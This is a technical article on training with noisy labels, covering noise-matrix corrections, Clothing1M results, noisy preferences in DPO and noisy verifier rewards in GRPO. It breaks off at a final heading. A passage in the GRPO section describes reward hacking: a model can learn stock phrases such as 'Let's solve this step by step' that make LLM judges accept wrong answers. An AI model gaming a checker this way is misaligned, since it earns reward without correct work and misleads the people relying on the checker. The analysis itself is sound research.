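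de Juan and colleagues report the error in T but not the accuracy of models trained with it. They also didn't test on Clothing1M, where the second assumption fails for sweaters and knitwear. The group most likely to carry the label "Sweater" there consists largely of knitwear, and no amount of data would change that. They acknowledge that rare classes can cause trouble and that the work grows with the number of classes.

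### What a wrong matrix does to the loss

If the learner uses an estimate T̂ in the backward loss, its expected value for the true classes is T T̂⁻¹ ℓ instead of ℓ. The bias is therefore

(T T̂⁻¹ − I) ℓ,

where I is the identity matrix. For two classes that flip at a true rate σ while the learner assumes s, a true positive has the expected loss (1 − k) · ℓ(+) + k · ℓ(−), with k = (σ − s)/(1 − 2s).

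Take an input with a clean probability of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, so that its noisy probability is 0.74:

| Assumed flip rate | k | Learned probability, backward | Learned probability, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | 1.10 (impossible) | 1 |

Assuming too low a noise rate leaves some noise uncorrected, while assuming too high a rate gives the backward loss no lower bound. At an assumed rate of 0.3, the average loss for a prediction p is −1.1 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p). As p approaches 1, this falls by about 0.23 each time the distance between them shrinks tenfold. In the earlier examples, the corrected loss fell without limit because each input had only one label, but here it does so even with unlimited data. The forward loss also pushes the prediction to 1, but its value levels off at 0.58.

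Both estimation methods can overstate the noise when classes overlap. With a true flip rate of 0.2 and clean probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the anchor method gave an estimate of 0.26 and the averaging method gave 0.308. Correcting with the first estimate turns a clean probability of 0.9 into 1, and correcting with the second turns it into 1.13.

The same mistake causes a larger bias when the labels are noisier, because the bias has 1 − 2s in its denominator. Overestimating a flip rate by 0.05 gives k = −0.1 if the true rate is 0.2 and k = −0.5 if the true rate is 0.4.

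Correcting with the average flip rate gives wrong probabilities if the noise varies between photographs, even when the average is exact. Suppose half of the photographs are clear and always get the right label, while the other half are ambiguous and have their labels flipped 40% of the time. The average flip rate is 0.2. If a clear photograph and an ambiguous one both have a clean probability of 0.9, correcting with this average gives learned probabilities of 1.17 for the clear one and 0.63 for the ambiguous one. The correction is too strong for the clear photographs and too weak for the ambiguous ones. Feng and colleagues simulate noise of this kind by dividing a dataset into 50 groups and using a different random matrix for each.

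### Accuracy on Clothing1M

Xiao and colleagues compared one matrix for all photographs with noise that varies by photograph. They trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on the checked and unchecked photographs together, and measured accuracy on the 10,526 checked test photographs:

| Training, 2015 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked photographs only | 72.63% |
| All photographs, with every label treated as true | 75.30% |
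| All photographs, one matrix | 76.22% |
| All photographs, noise that depends on the photograph | 78.24% |

The single matrix came from the checked labels, so estimation error was small. Using this matrix added 0.9 points, while the model with varying noise added 2.9. On CIFAR-10 with artificial noise that depended only on the class, the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other at every noise level. The advantage on Clothing1M therefore probably comes from real differences between photographs and not just from the second network. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the table gives one figure per method and no measure of variation between runs.

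A year later Patrini and colleagues tested their corrections with a 50-layer ResNet that had first learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also counted T from the checked photographs:

| Training, 2016 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One million noisy photographs, no correction | 68.94% |
| The same, backward correction | 69.13% |
| The same, forward correction | 69.84% |
| About 50,000 checked photographs only | 75.19% |
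| Forward correction, then further training on the checked photographs | 80.38% |

With 10,526 test photographs, an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of about 0.45 points. The 0.2-point gain from backward correction is within one standard error, and the 0.9-point gain from forward correction is modest. By contrast, forward correction with the true matrix added more than 30 points on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise.

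Training on the checked photographs alone worked better than training on a million noisy ones with any correction. The 80.38% result was the best on the dataset at the time, but we can't tell from it how much the correction contributed. To save time, Patrini and colleagues gave further training only to the forward-corrected network, so there is no comparable result for the uncorrected one.

*Product Image Recognition with Guidance Learning and Noisy Supervision* (2019) compared several methods on the same kind of network. Training on the noisy and checked photographs together without correction gave 71.61% accuracy. CleanNet, which learns from checked examples how far to trust each label, reached 74.14%, and the paper's own method, in which a network trained on all the data guides a second one, reached 75.76%. After further training on the checked photographs, CleanNet reached 79.9% and the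 best competing method reached 81.5%, so forward correction was no longer ahead but still close.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use the estimated matrix T to repair labels. They train one network on all the data and another on examples whose labels the networks agree with. They estimate T by treating the second network's predictions as the true classes, then train with T in the loss, which for ordinary labels is the forward loss. Once training settles, they blend the model's predictions into the labels and repeat the process.

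On 32,100 photographs from Clothing1M, the share of wrong labels fell from 38.3% to 28.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best of the other repair methods. A weakness is that the trusted examples are selected using the networks' own predictions. A network trained on sellers' labels to classify sweaters as "Knitwear" will predict that label, so the mislabelled sweaters will enter the trusted set. The formula for T also averages over predicted classes, so it has the same bias as the averaging method and treats real ambiguity as noise.

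## Preference labels used to train language models

Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant uses labels that compare two answers to the same prompt, rather than labels that name a class. A person or another model marks the better answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on such training, credits DPO with making this training accessible to many more research groups.

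DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the copy. The margin m is β times the difference between this number for the marked winner and for the loser, where β controls how far the model moves from the copy. The model's implied probability that the marked winner is better is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is minus its logarithm:

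log(1 + e^(−m)).

This is the logistic loss for binary classification, where the label records which of the two answers won. The underlying Bradley–Terry model already allows for some randomness, since people choose the better answer with a probability that grows with the difference in quality. A margin of 2.2 means a 90% chance of winning.

### The corrected DPO loss

Suppose each label names the wrong answer with probability ε (here a flip rate, not the privacy parameter). The backward loss for binary labels with equal flip rates is

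[(1 − ε) · log(1 + e^(−m)) − ε · log(1 + e^m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since log(1 + e^m) equals log(1 + e^(−m)) + m, this simplifies to

log(1 + e^(−m)) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

As m grows, the logarithm approaches zero and the other term keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. At m = 10, the loss is about −3.3 for ε = 0.2 and −20 for ε = 0.4.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed this loss in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that it is unbiased and derived its gradient. Plain DPO pushes up the margin of each pair with a force of 1 minus the model's probability for the marked winner. The corrected loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that force on every pair. If ε = 0.4 and the model gives the marked winner a probability of 0.99, the force is 0.01 without correction and 2.01 with it. When the label is wrong, the extra force pushes in the wrong direction. Averaged over the random label flips, plain DPO's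 push toward the true winner is too weak by exactly ε, and the extra force makes up the difference.

Their guarantee is that the gap in average reward between the trained model's answers and those of the best possible model shrinks like √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. The learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, the same multiple as for other binary labels with equal flip rates. This result applies to models that are linear in fixed features, as when only the last layer is trainable, and requires the starting model to write varied enough answers. For full neural networks, their bound on the error of the learned parameters contains a term that does not shrink with more data.

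In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier decided which continuation was better, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The table gives the average score from the same classifier, where higher is more positive, after 1,000 training steps with DPO and after RLHF with a reward model trained for 1,000 steps:

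| Method | Clean labels, no correction | Flipped labels, no correction | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| RLHF | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

By the sample-size formula, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are equivalent to about 400 clean ones. The corrected model still matched clean training after only 200 steps, so the task was easy. The 1,000 steps are also fewer than two passes through the data, so the model has little time to memorise wrong labels and exploit the loss's lack of a lower bound.

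They also used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, whose flip rate is unknown, so they tried four values of ε and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, correction raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing.

### A less favourable test

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, gave the corrected loss the true rate of the flips they had added. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for one pass on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, the Anthropic dialogues and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini then compared the model's answers with reference answers. These are the win rates in percent, for plain DPO, smoothing, backward correction and a sigmoid loss, in that order:

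| Labels flipped | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 / 84.3 / 84.4 / 85.8 | 60.3 / 60.2 / 60.4 / 63.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 / 80.8 / 81.6 / 84.4 | 58.3 / 56.8 / 58.1 / 63.5 |
| 40% | 79.6 / 79.7 / 79.7 / 82.1 | 55.5 / 54.4 / 55.2 / 60.7 |

The correction made no visible difference at any noise level. One possible reason is that every margin starts at zero, where the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.5 under plain DPO and 0.5/(1 − 2ε) under the corrected loss. The corrected gradient is then the plain gradient times a constant, which has largely no effect under common optimisers such as Adam because they rescale gradients. The two losses produce different updates only once the margins have grown, which probably happens faster when a single feature such as sentiment decides every pair.

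The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), did best. Its values for m and −m add up to 1, so random flips only shift and rescale its risk, as with the zero-one loss, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. The drawback is that it recovers which answer is better but not by how much. It was already three points ahead on UltraFeedback with no flips added, so its robustness to flips explains only part of its lead.

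The test also suggests that DPO tolerates random flips fairly well, since flipping 40% of the labels lowered its score by less than five points on either dataset. By contrast, *ROPO* (2024) cites a result in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. It also reports that many studies found noise of 20% to 40% in preference data.

*Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) extends the corrected loss to a variant of DPO that uses separate feedback on segments of an answer.

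### Smoothing as correction in the wrong direction

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 under the name "conservative DPO". At a smoothing rate s, the loss is

(1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−m)) + s · log(1 + e^m).

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss with s = ε from the forward loss as a response to flipped labels, but the two losses have their minima in different places. For a model that gives the marked winner a probability of q, the forward loss is −log[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)]. Moving the logarithm inside the weighted average gives an upper bound on the forward loss, and that bound is the smoothed loss.

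Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of labels flip, so that 74% of the labels favour A. The table gives the probability that each loss teaches the model with unlimited data. The last two columns give the force toward the marked winner when the model's prediction for A is 0.9:

| Loss | Learned probability | Force if the label is A | Force if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
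| Plain DPO | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Smoothing at rate 0.2 | 0.644 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Backward correction | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| Forward correction | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Smoothing moves the prediction further from the truth than making no correction. It in effect adds a second round of noise, as does the Bayesian inverse computed from class frequencies.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject the forward loss and smoothing because both are biased. But the forward loss's bias doesn't move its minimum if the model is flexible enough. Their experiments do not include the forward loss, so it is unclear whether it would have done as well as the backward loss.

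The backward loss is itself a form of smoothing. Its weights, (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), add up to 1, so it equals the smoothed loss with

s = −ε/(1 − 2ε).

When preference labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2, correcting the loss is equivalent to label smoothing with a rate of −1/3. Flips move the observed preference probability toward one half, and positive smoothing would move it further in that direction, so a negative rate is needed to move it back. *To Smooth or Not?* proves the equivalence for symmetric noise.

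Positive smoothing can still help on finite data. Most pairs appear in a dataset only once, so plain DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising every pair's margin indefinitely, including pairs with wrong labels. With smoothing at rate 0.2, raising a margin past 1.39, where the predicted probability is 0.8, no longer lowers the loss. If the best smoothing rate on a finite set of clean labels is s*, the best rate on flipped labels in the same paper's analysis is (s* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With s* = 0.2, that gives 0.125 at 10% flips, 0 at 20% and −0.25 at 30%. The best rate is therefore negative only when the flip rate exceeds s*.

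Its experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs partly agree. With 20% symmetric noise, plain training reached 85.1% accuracy, and the strongest positive and the strongest negative smoothing both reached 88.9%. With 60% noise, plain training reached 75.3%, positive smoothing 73.2% and negative smoothing 77.4%. Training worked better when it started with the plain loss and switched to negative smoothing later.

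A negative rate that is too strong does much more damage than a positive rate that is too strong. On a small benchmark with 10% flips, the right negative rate gave an average loss of 0.198, close to the 0.180 for plain training on clean labels. On the same benchmark, the negative rate suited to 30% flips gave an average loss of about −62,000.

### Disagreement that is not error

These corrections assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε, so no group of similar pairs could have more than a share 1 − ε of its labels for one side. With a flip rate of 0.2, one label in five would go against an answer that everyone truly preferred. So if annotators agree 98% of the time on easy pairs, such as a correct answer against gibberish, the flip rate for those pairs is at most 2%, even if annotators often disagree on other pairs in the dataset.

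Nishimori and colleagues note that their analysis is limited because annotators are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones. Their proof that unequal flip rates reduce to a single rate also has a gap. In one of their examples, annotators favour a particular model's answers regardless of quality. Suppose that model's answer is truly better in 80% of pairs, where the label is always right, and worse in the other 20%, where half the labels are wrong. The average flip rate is then 10%. Correcting with this rate leaves the observed preference in the 20% at (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5, so the model learns that the two answers are equally good. In the other 80%, the corrected probability is (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125, which is impossible.

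Annotators may also genuinely disagree. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that its annotators disagreed about the better answer in 24% of the pairs, not counting those where nobody had a clear preference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates mistakes, such as lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference labels are part of the diversity of human values, not errors, and recommends publishing each annotator's labels. HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores but now includes the individual ones.

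A flip rate treats real disagreement between users as labelling error. Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, and nobody makes a mistake. Correcting for 20% flips raises the 0.7 to 0.83 and nearly doubles the margin in log-odds, from 0.85 to 1.61, so the trained model favours the short answer far more strongly than its users do. If 85% preferred the short answer, the corrected probability would be 1.08, which is impossible.

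As with the sweater photographs, the labels alone can't show which are careless and which reflect a difference of opinion. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers before choosing. Re-reading was associated with more agreement, and long or looping reading paths with less. Such records might help identify careless labels, but an association across a dataset doesn't show which individual labels are wrong.

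Giving each annotator their own flip rate would be more realistic than using one rate for everybody. *RE-PO* criticizes standard methods for treating all labels as equally reliable even though annotators differ in expertise and effort. But sorting annotators into reliable and unreliable groups may not work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's judgements varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline. Most people were more consistent than the baseline, and inconsistency varied smoothly across people, with no split between good and bad annotators.

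### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace preference labels with a checker. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive scores more likely. The rewards are noisy when tests miss bugs or a checker rejects a correct answer in an unusual format.

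El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied Natarajan and colleagues' correction to these rewards. If the checker rejects right answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b, the corrected reward is

- (1 − b)/(1 − a − b) for an accepted answer,
- −b/(1 − a − b) for a rejected one.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, these are 1.29 and −0.14, and their expected value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

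This correction has no effect in GRPO. It only multiplies the reward by a constant and shifts it, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its value under a perfect checker. To estimate it, they subtract the variance added by the checker's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. If half the answers are right, then with a perfect checker right answers score 2 standard deviations above wrong ones on average. With the noisy checker the gap is 1.41, and dividing by the estimated standard deviation restores it to 2.

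Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, needs only the corrected reward. They tested it by flipping rewards at known rates and measured accuracy, in percent, with a perfect checker. GSM8K contains school-level word problems and MATH harder competition problems:

| Model and test | Clean rewards | Wrong accepted / right rejected | No correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
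| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 10% / 20% | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 40% / 50% | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 10% / 20% | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 40% / 50% | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 30% / 40% | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Correction helped in every row, but removing bias can't explain why Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the gains partly reflect a better learning rate and a better weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the same error rates for every prompt, the correction multiplies every score in Dr. GRPO by 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.43 at the mildest noise in the table and 10 at the heaviest. This has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening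 the penalty.

They then used real reward models as checkers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions, and counted each checker's mistakes. One reward model accepted 22% of the wrong solutions and rejected 32% of the right ones, and another accepted 2% and rejected 39%. The rates during training could differ, because altered solutions may be easier or harder to catch than a language model's own mistakes. With Dr. GRPO, correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the checker accepted 53% of wrong programs, and correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for the other.

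The GRPO results with these checkers also show how much accuracy can vary by chance. Correcting only the reward should give the same training as no correction, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one checker and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The full correction reached 79.1% and 75.2%, gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points over no correction. Both gains are smaller than the 3.7-point difference, with the first checker, between two methods that should be identical.

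Whether noisy rewards need correcting depends on the training objective. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO as a process that shifts probability between right and wrong answers, in a direction that depends only on the sign of 1 − a − b. If 1 − a − b is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise only slows the process. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. El Mansouri and colleagues include the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they prove that noise then leads to a strictly worse final model. Noise weakens the reward signal, so the penalty holds the model closer to its starting point.

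Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when 1 − a − b is 0.5, but the slowdown can be larger. Their formulas show that if the checker ever rejects right answers, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t². Cutting a small error rate to a hundredth of its value then takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times.

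Both analyses assume that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. But a model can learn to give the wrong answers that the checker accepts most often. El Mansouri and colleagues cite work in which stock phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" led language models used as judges to accept incorrect solutions. If a checker accepts every answer with a phrase but only 80% of right answers without it, a model earns the most reward by adding the phrase. Correcting the reward doesn't change this, because the correction gives the same reward to every accepted answer.

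## Neural networks given the exact noise matrix

Forward correction added more than 30 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise but less than one on Clothing1M. Researchers have usually attributed such gaps to poor estimates of T, which implies that a network given the exact matrix would do as well as the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving forward correction the true T and training for much longer than usual. Accuracy on clean test photographs rose early, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

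The experiments used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photographs. Standard runs lasted 120 epochs (passes through the data) and long runs lasted 800. The experiments left out extras such as averaging several networks, so that only the loss differed between runs. The noise levels were 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% for symmetric noise and 40% for confusions between similar classes.

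Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* that forward correction can miss the best classifier even with the true matrix, because a network trained on a finite dataset may estimate the noisy label probabilities badly.

### Why memorisation undoes the correction

For one photograph with observed label ỹ, the forward loss is −ln Σ_k T_kỹ p_k. The sum is an average of the entries in column ỹ of T, weighted by the model's probabilities p_k, so it is highest when all the weight is on the largest entry. The loss for this photograph is therefore lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the class with the largest entry in that column.

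Under symmetric noise, the largest entry in each column of the noise matrix is on the diagonal, as long as the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. The corrected loss and plain cross-entropy are then both lowest at p_ỹ = 1, where the network predicts the noisy label with certainty. A network that can fit every photograph separately therefore ends up with the same predictions under both losses, whether or not the matrix is exact.

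The guarantee for forward correction applies to the population risk, which averages the loss over every label each input could have received. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" in a dataset with ten classes and 50% symmetric noise. The diagonal entries of T are 0.5 and the others are 0.056.

| Prediction | Loss on the one label "dog" | Average loss over all possible labels |
|---|---|---|
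| Certainly a cat | 2.89 | 1.79 |
| Certainly a dog | 0.69 | 2.77 |

The average loss over all possible labels is lower for "cat", as the theorem implies. But the training set contains only the label "dog", and on that label the wrong answer has a much lower loss. The backward loss also favours the wrong answer on single labels, and there it has no lower bound. The forward loss stops falling at 0.69, but by then the network already predicts "dog".

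With other kinds of noise the memorised answer can differ from the label. If cat and dog labels swap 60% of the time, the largest entry in the "cat" column belongs to dogs. A memorising network with forward correction then calls every photograph labelled "cat" a dog, and is right 60% of the time instead of 40%. Feng and colleagues give a less fortunate example:

| | Observed "bird" | Observed "dog" | Observed "cat" |
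|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Truly dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Truly cat | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Every class keeps its own label more often than it gets any other, but the largest entries in the three columns are in the rows for bird, bird and dog. The memorising network therefore never predicts "cat". If the classes are equally common, it is right 43% of the time, compared with 41% without correction.

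### How far accuracy falls

Feng and colleagues derive the final accuracy under symmetric noise by assuming that the training set contains every possible input, each with one random label. For photographs with one definite class, networks trained with either loss then end at an accuracy of 1 minus the flip rate. Real test photographs are not in the training set, but a memorising network tends to give a new photograph the labels of the training photographs it most resembles, and those labels are wrong at the same rate.

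Published results allow a rough check. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, trained the same kind of network for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10 and reported the average accuracy over the last ten. They made symmetric noise by redrawing a share of the labels from all ten classes, so some redrawn labels are right by luck:

| Labels redrawn | Labels still right | Final accuracy, no correction | Final accuracy, forward |
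|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| 80% | 28% | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 19% | 16.8% | 18.8% |

The agreement is close, but it is weaker evidence about exact matrices because this baseline follows Patrini and colleagues, who often estimated T, so the baseline may not have used the true matrix.

With the true matrix and shorter training, the fall is much smaller. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, ran forward correction for 200 epochs with the known T, and compared the end of training with a stopping point chosen in advance on a small clean set:

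| Noise | Stopped early | After 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% between similar classes | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 27.8% | 24.9% |

A network that had memorised its labels at 50% noise would have an accuracy near 50%, not 89%. So training leads toward the collapse, but 200 epochs can be too few to reach it.

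The gradient under forward correction may explain why networks take so long to fit wrong labels. Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", but the network has learned to recognize the cat and gives "dog" a probability of 0.001. With plain cross-entropy, the gradient that raises the dog score has a magnitude of nearly 1. With forward correction at 50% noise, its magnitude is about 0.008 and grows only as the dog probability grows. If the scores for each photograph could move separately, the network would take about 18 times as long to fit the wrong label. Real networks share weights between photographs, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the number of epochs.

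Feng and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same weak gradients. The gradient vanishes as the network nears certainty in any prediction, so they argue that a network that has settled on the noisy label stays there even if the loss is lower elsewhere. This is right, but the weak gradient also protects, for a while, a network that has settled on the true class.

### Where the early gain comes from

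Before the collapse, forward correction does better than plain training, and Feng and colleagues explain this with the population theory. They argue that early in training a network learns general patterns and is close to the ideal solution, so the correction improves accuracy only at inputs where noise changes the most probable class. They say ambiguous photographs are the most likely to be such inputs, and that CIFAR-100 gains more because its classes are harder to tell apart.

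This can work for some kinds of noise. If 40% of deer become "horse", a photograph that is 70% likely to be a deer gets the label "deer" only 42% of the time, so plain training learns the wrong class and the correction fixes the error. It can't work for symmetric noise, where the noisy probability of each class is a constant plus a positive multiple of the clean one, so the order of the classes never changes, however ambiguous the photograph is. The set of inputs that Feng and colleagues rely on is then empty, and their theorem gives an accuracy gain of zero. Symmetric noise does change confidence in the population, and the correction should help with that.

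So the gain in accuracy has to come from finite data, a limited model or the path of training. The gradient offers one candidate. Take the ten classes at 50% noise again, and a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9:

| Label on the photograph | Push toward the label, plain | Push toward the label, forward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.10 | 0.088 |
| Wrong, with a predicted probability of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.073 |

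Forward correction barely changes the effect of a correct label on training and makes the effect of a wrong one about 14 times weaker. It works like a soft form of sample selection, in which the model's predictions determine how much each label counts. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before they fit individual wrong labels, so in the early epochs those predictions are mostly good.

Zhang and colleagues give the threshold at which the corrected loss implies that another class is more likely than the given label to be the true one. Under symmetric noise at rate σ with K classes, this happens when the model's predicted probability for the other class is more than (1 − σ)(K − 1)/σ times its probability for the labeled class. For ten classes, the threshold is 9 at 50% noise and 2.25 at 80%.

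With 100 classes and 50% noise the ratio is 99, so under this account the softening should start later and the gain should be smaller on CIFAR-100. The final accuracies in a 2023 test by Toner and Storkey (below) fit this, since forward correction at 40% noise gained 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. But Feng and colleagues report a more pronounced early peak on CIFAR-100, which neither explanation covers.

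In another experiment, they froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on its output, to get close to the ideal solution. Forward correction improved accuracy, especially at high noise, and they again attribute this to inputs where noise changes the most likely class. For symmetric noise, the linear classifier's limited capacity is a more likely explanation. To fit the noisy labels exactly, it would have to level off at a probability of 0.5 for every clear photograph of a cat, and a softmax of linear scores can't do that. With forward correction, the noise matrix lowers the probability to 0.5, so the classifier only has to output a probability near 1. Calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy) also improved steadily, as the population theory predicts.

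### The information argument

Feng and colleagues add a third explanation, that noisy labels carry too little information. They use the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, to prove that a noisy label can't give a learner more information about the true class probabilities than a clean label does.

With ten equally common classes, a clean label carries 3.32 bits of information about the class, and a label with 50% symmetric noise carries 0.74. So 50,000 noisy labels carry about as much information as 11,000 clean ones. The ratio is similar to the sample-size multiples for binary labels.

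But the limited information in the labels doesn't explain the collapse. The dataset carries the same information at epoch 50 as at epoch 800, while accuracy rises and then falls. The limit also applies to every method, yet DivideMix reaches 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels redrawn. The labels contain enough information to learn from, but the corrected loss lets the network fit each one, and accuracy falls. Scarce information does matter in that each photograph has only one label, so nothing in the data contradicts the label the network memorises.

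### Setting a floor under the loss

In the cat example, a perfect model has an average forward loss of 1.79, because it can't predict which labels the noise has changed, while a memorising network reaches 0.69. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, use this gap to detect memorisation. They prove that no model can have an expected loss on noisy data below the average entropy of the noisy labels, which is the uncertainty that remains about a label when its true probabilities are known. On a large dataset, a training loss below that level almost certainly means the network has fitted the noise.

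Their remedy replaces the average loss of each batch with

|average loss − B|,

where B is the floor. Above B, training goes on as usual. Below B the gradient changes sign, and the network unlearns until the loss is back at the floor. Ishida and colleagues had proposed the same device in 2020 for training in general, without a rule for choosing B. Toner and Storkey supply one. They assume that each photograph has one definite class and that the noise is symmetric at rate σ. The floor is then

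B = −(1 − σ) ln(1 − σ) − σ ln(σ/(K − 1)).

For two classes at 40% noise, the floor B is 0.673, whereas a memorising network would reach a training loss of 0.511. The rule needs only the noise rate because it assumes symmetric noise, which has the highest entropy of any noise at a given rate. The floor is therefore never too low for photographs with definite classes, but it can be far too high. With ten classes at 40% noise, B is 1.55. If every class were confused with just one other, the right value would be 0.67, and the network would stop learning much too early. A learner who knows T can avoid this, since for balanced classes the right floor is the average entropy of the rows of T.

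They trained an 18-layer network for 120 epochs. These are the average test accuracies over three runs with symmetric noise, in percent:

| Dataset and noise | Plain | Plain with floor | Forward | Forward with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 76.9 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 59.9 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.3 | 50.9 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 35.3 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 50.2 |

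At 40% noise the floor added about seven points to forward correction on both datasets. At 20% it added two points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the floor alone did about as well as forward correction alone, although it uses one number instead of a matrix. Combining them did better than either.

Toner and Storkey tested the floor on CIFAR-100 with labels corrupted only within groups of similar classes. It lowered forward correction's accuracy by one point at 20% noise and raised it by 2.4 points at 40%. They gave the loss a symmetric noise matrix, so both the correction and the floor were wrong for this noise.

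The floor limits the average loss, not the loss on each photograph, so a network could memorise some wrong labels and stay above the floor by fitting some right ones badly. Toner and Storkey acknowledge that many different models have a training loss equal to B. Setting the noise rate too low lets the network overfit, and setting it too high stops it from learning. In their tests, rates near the true one gave the best results.

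### Other ways to stop the network memorising

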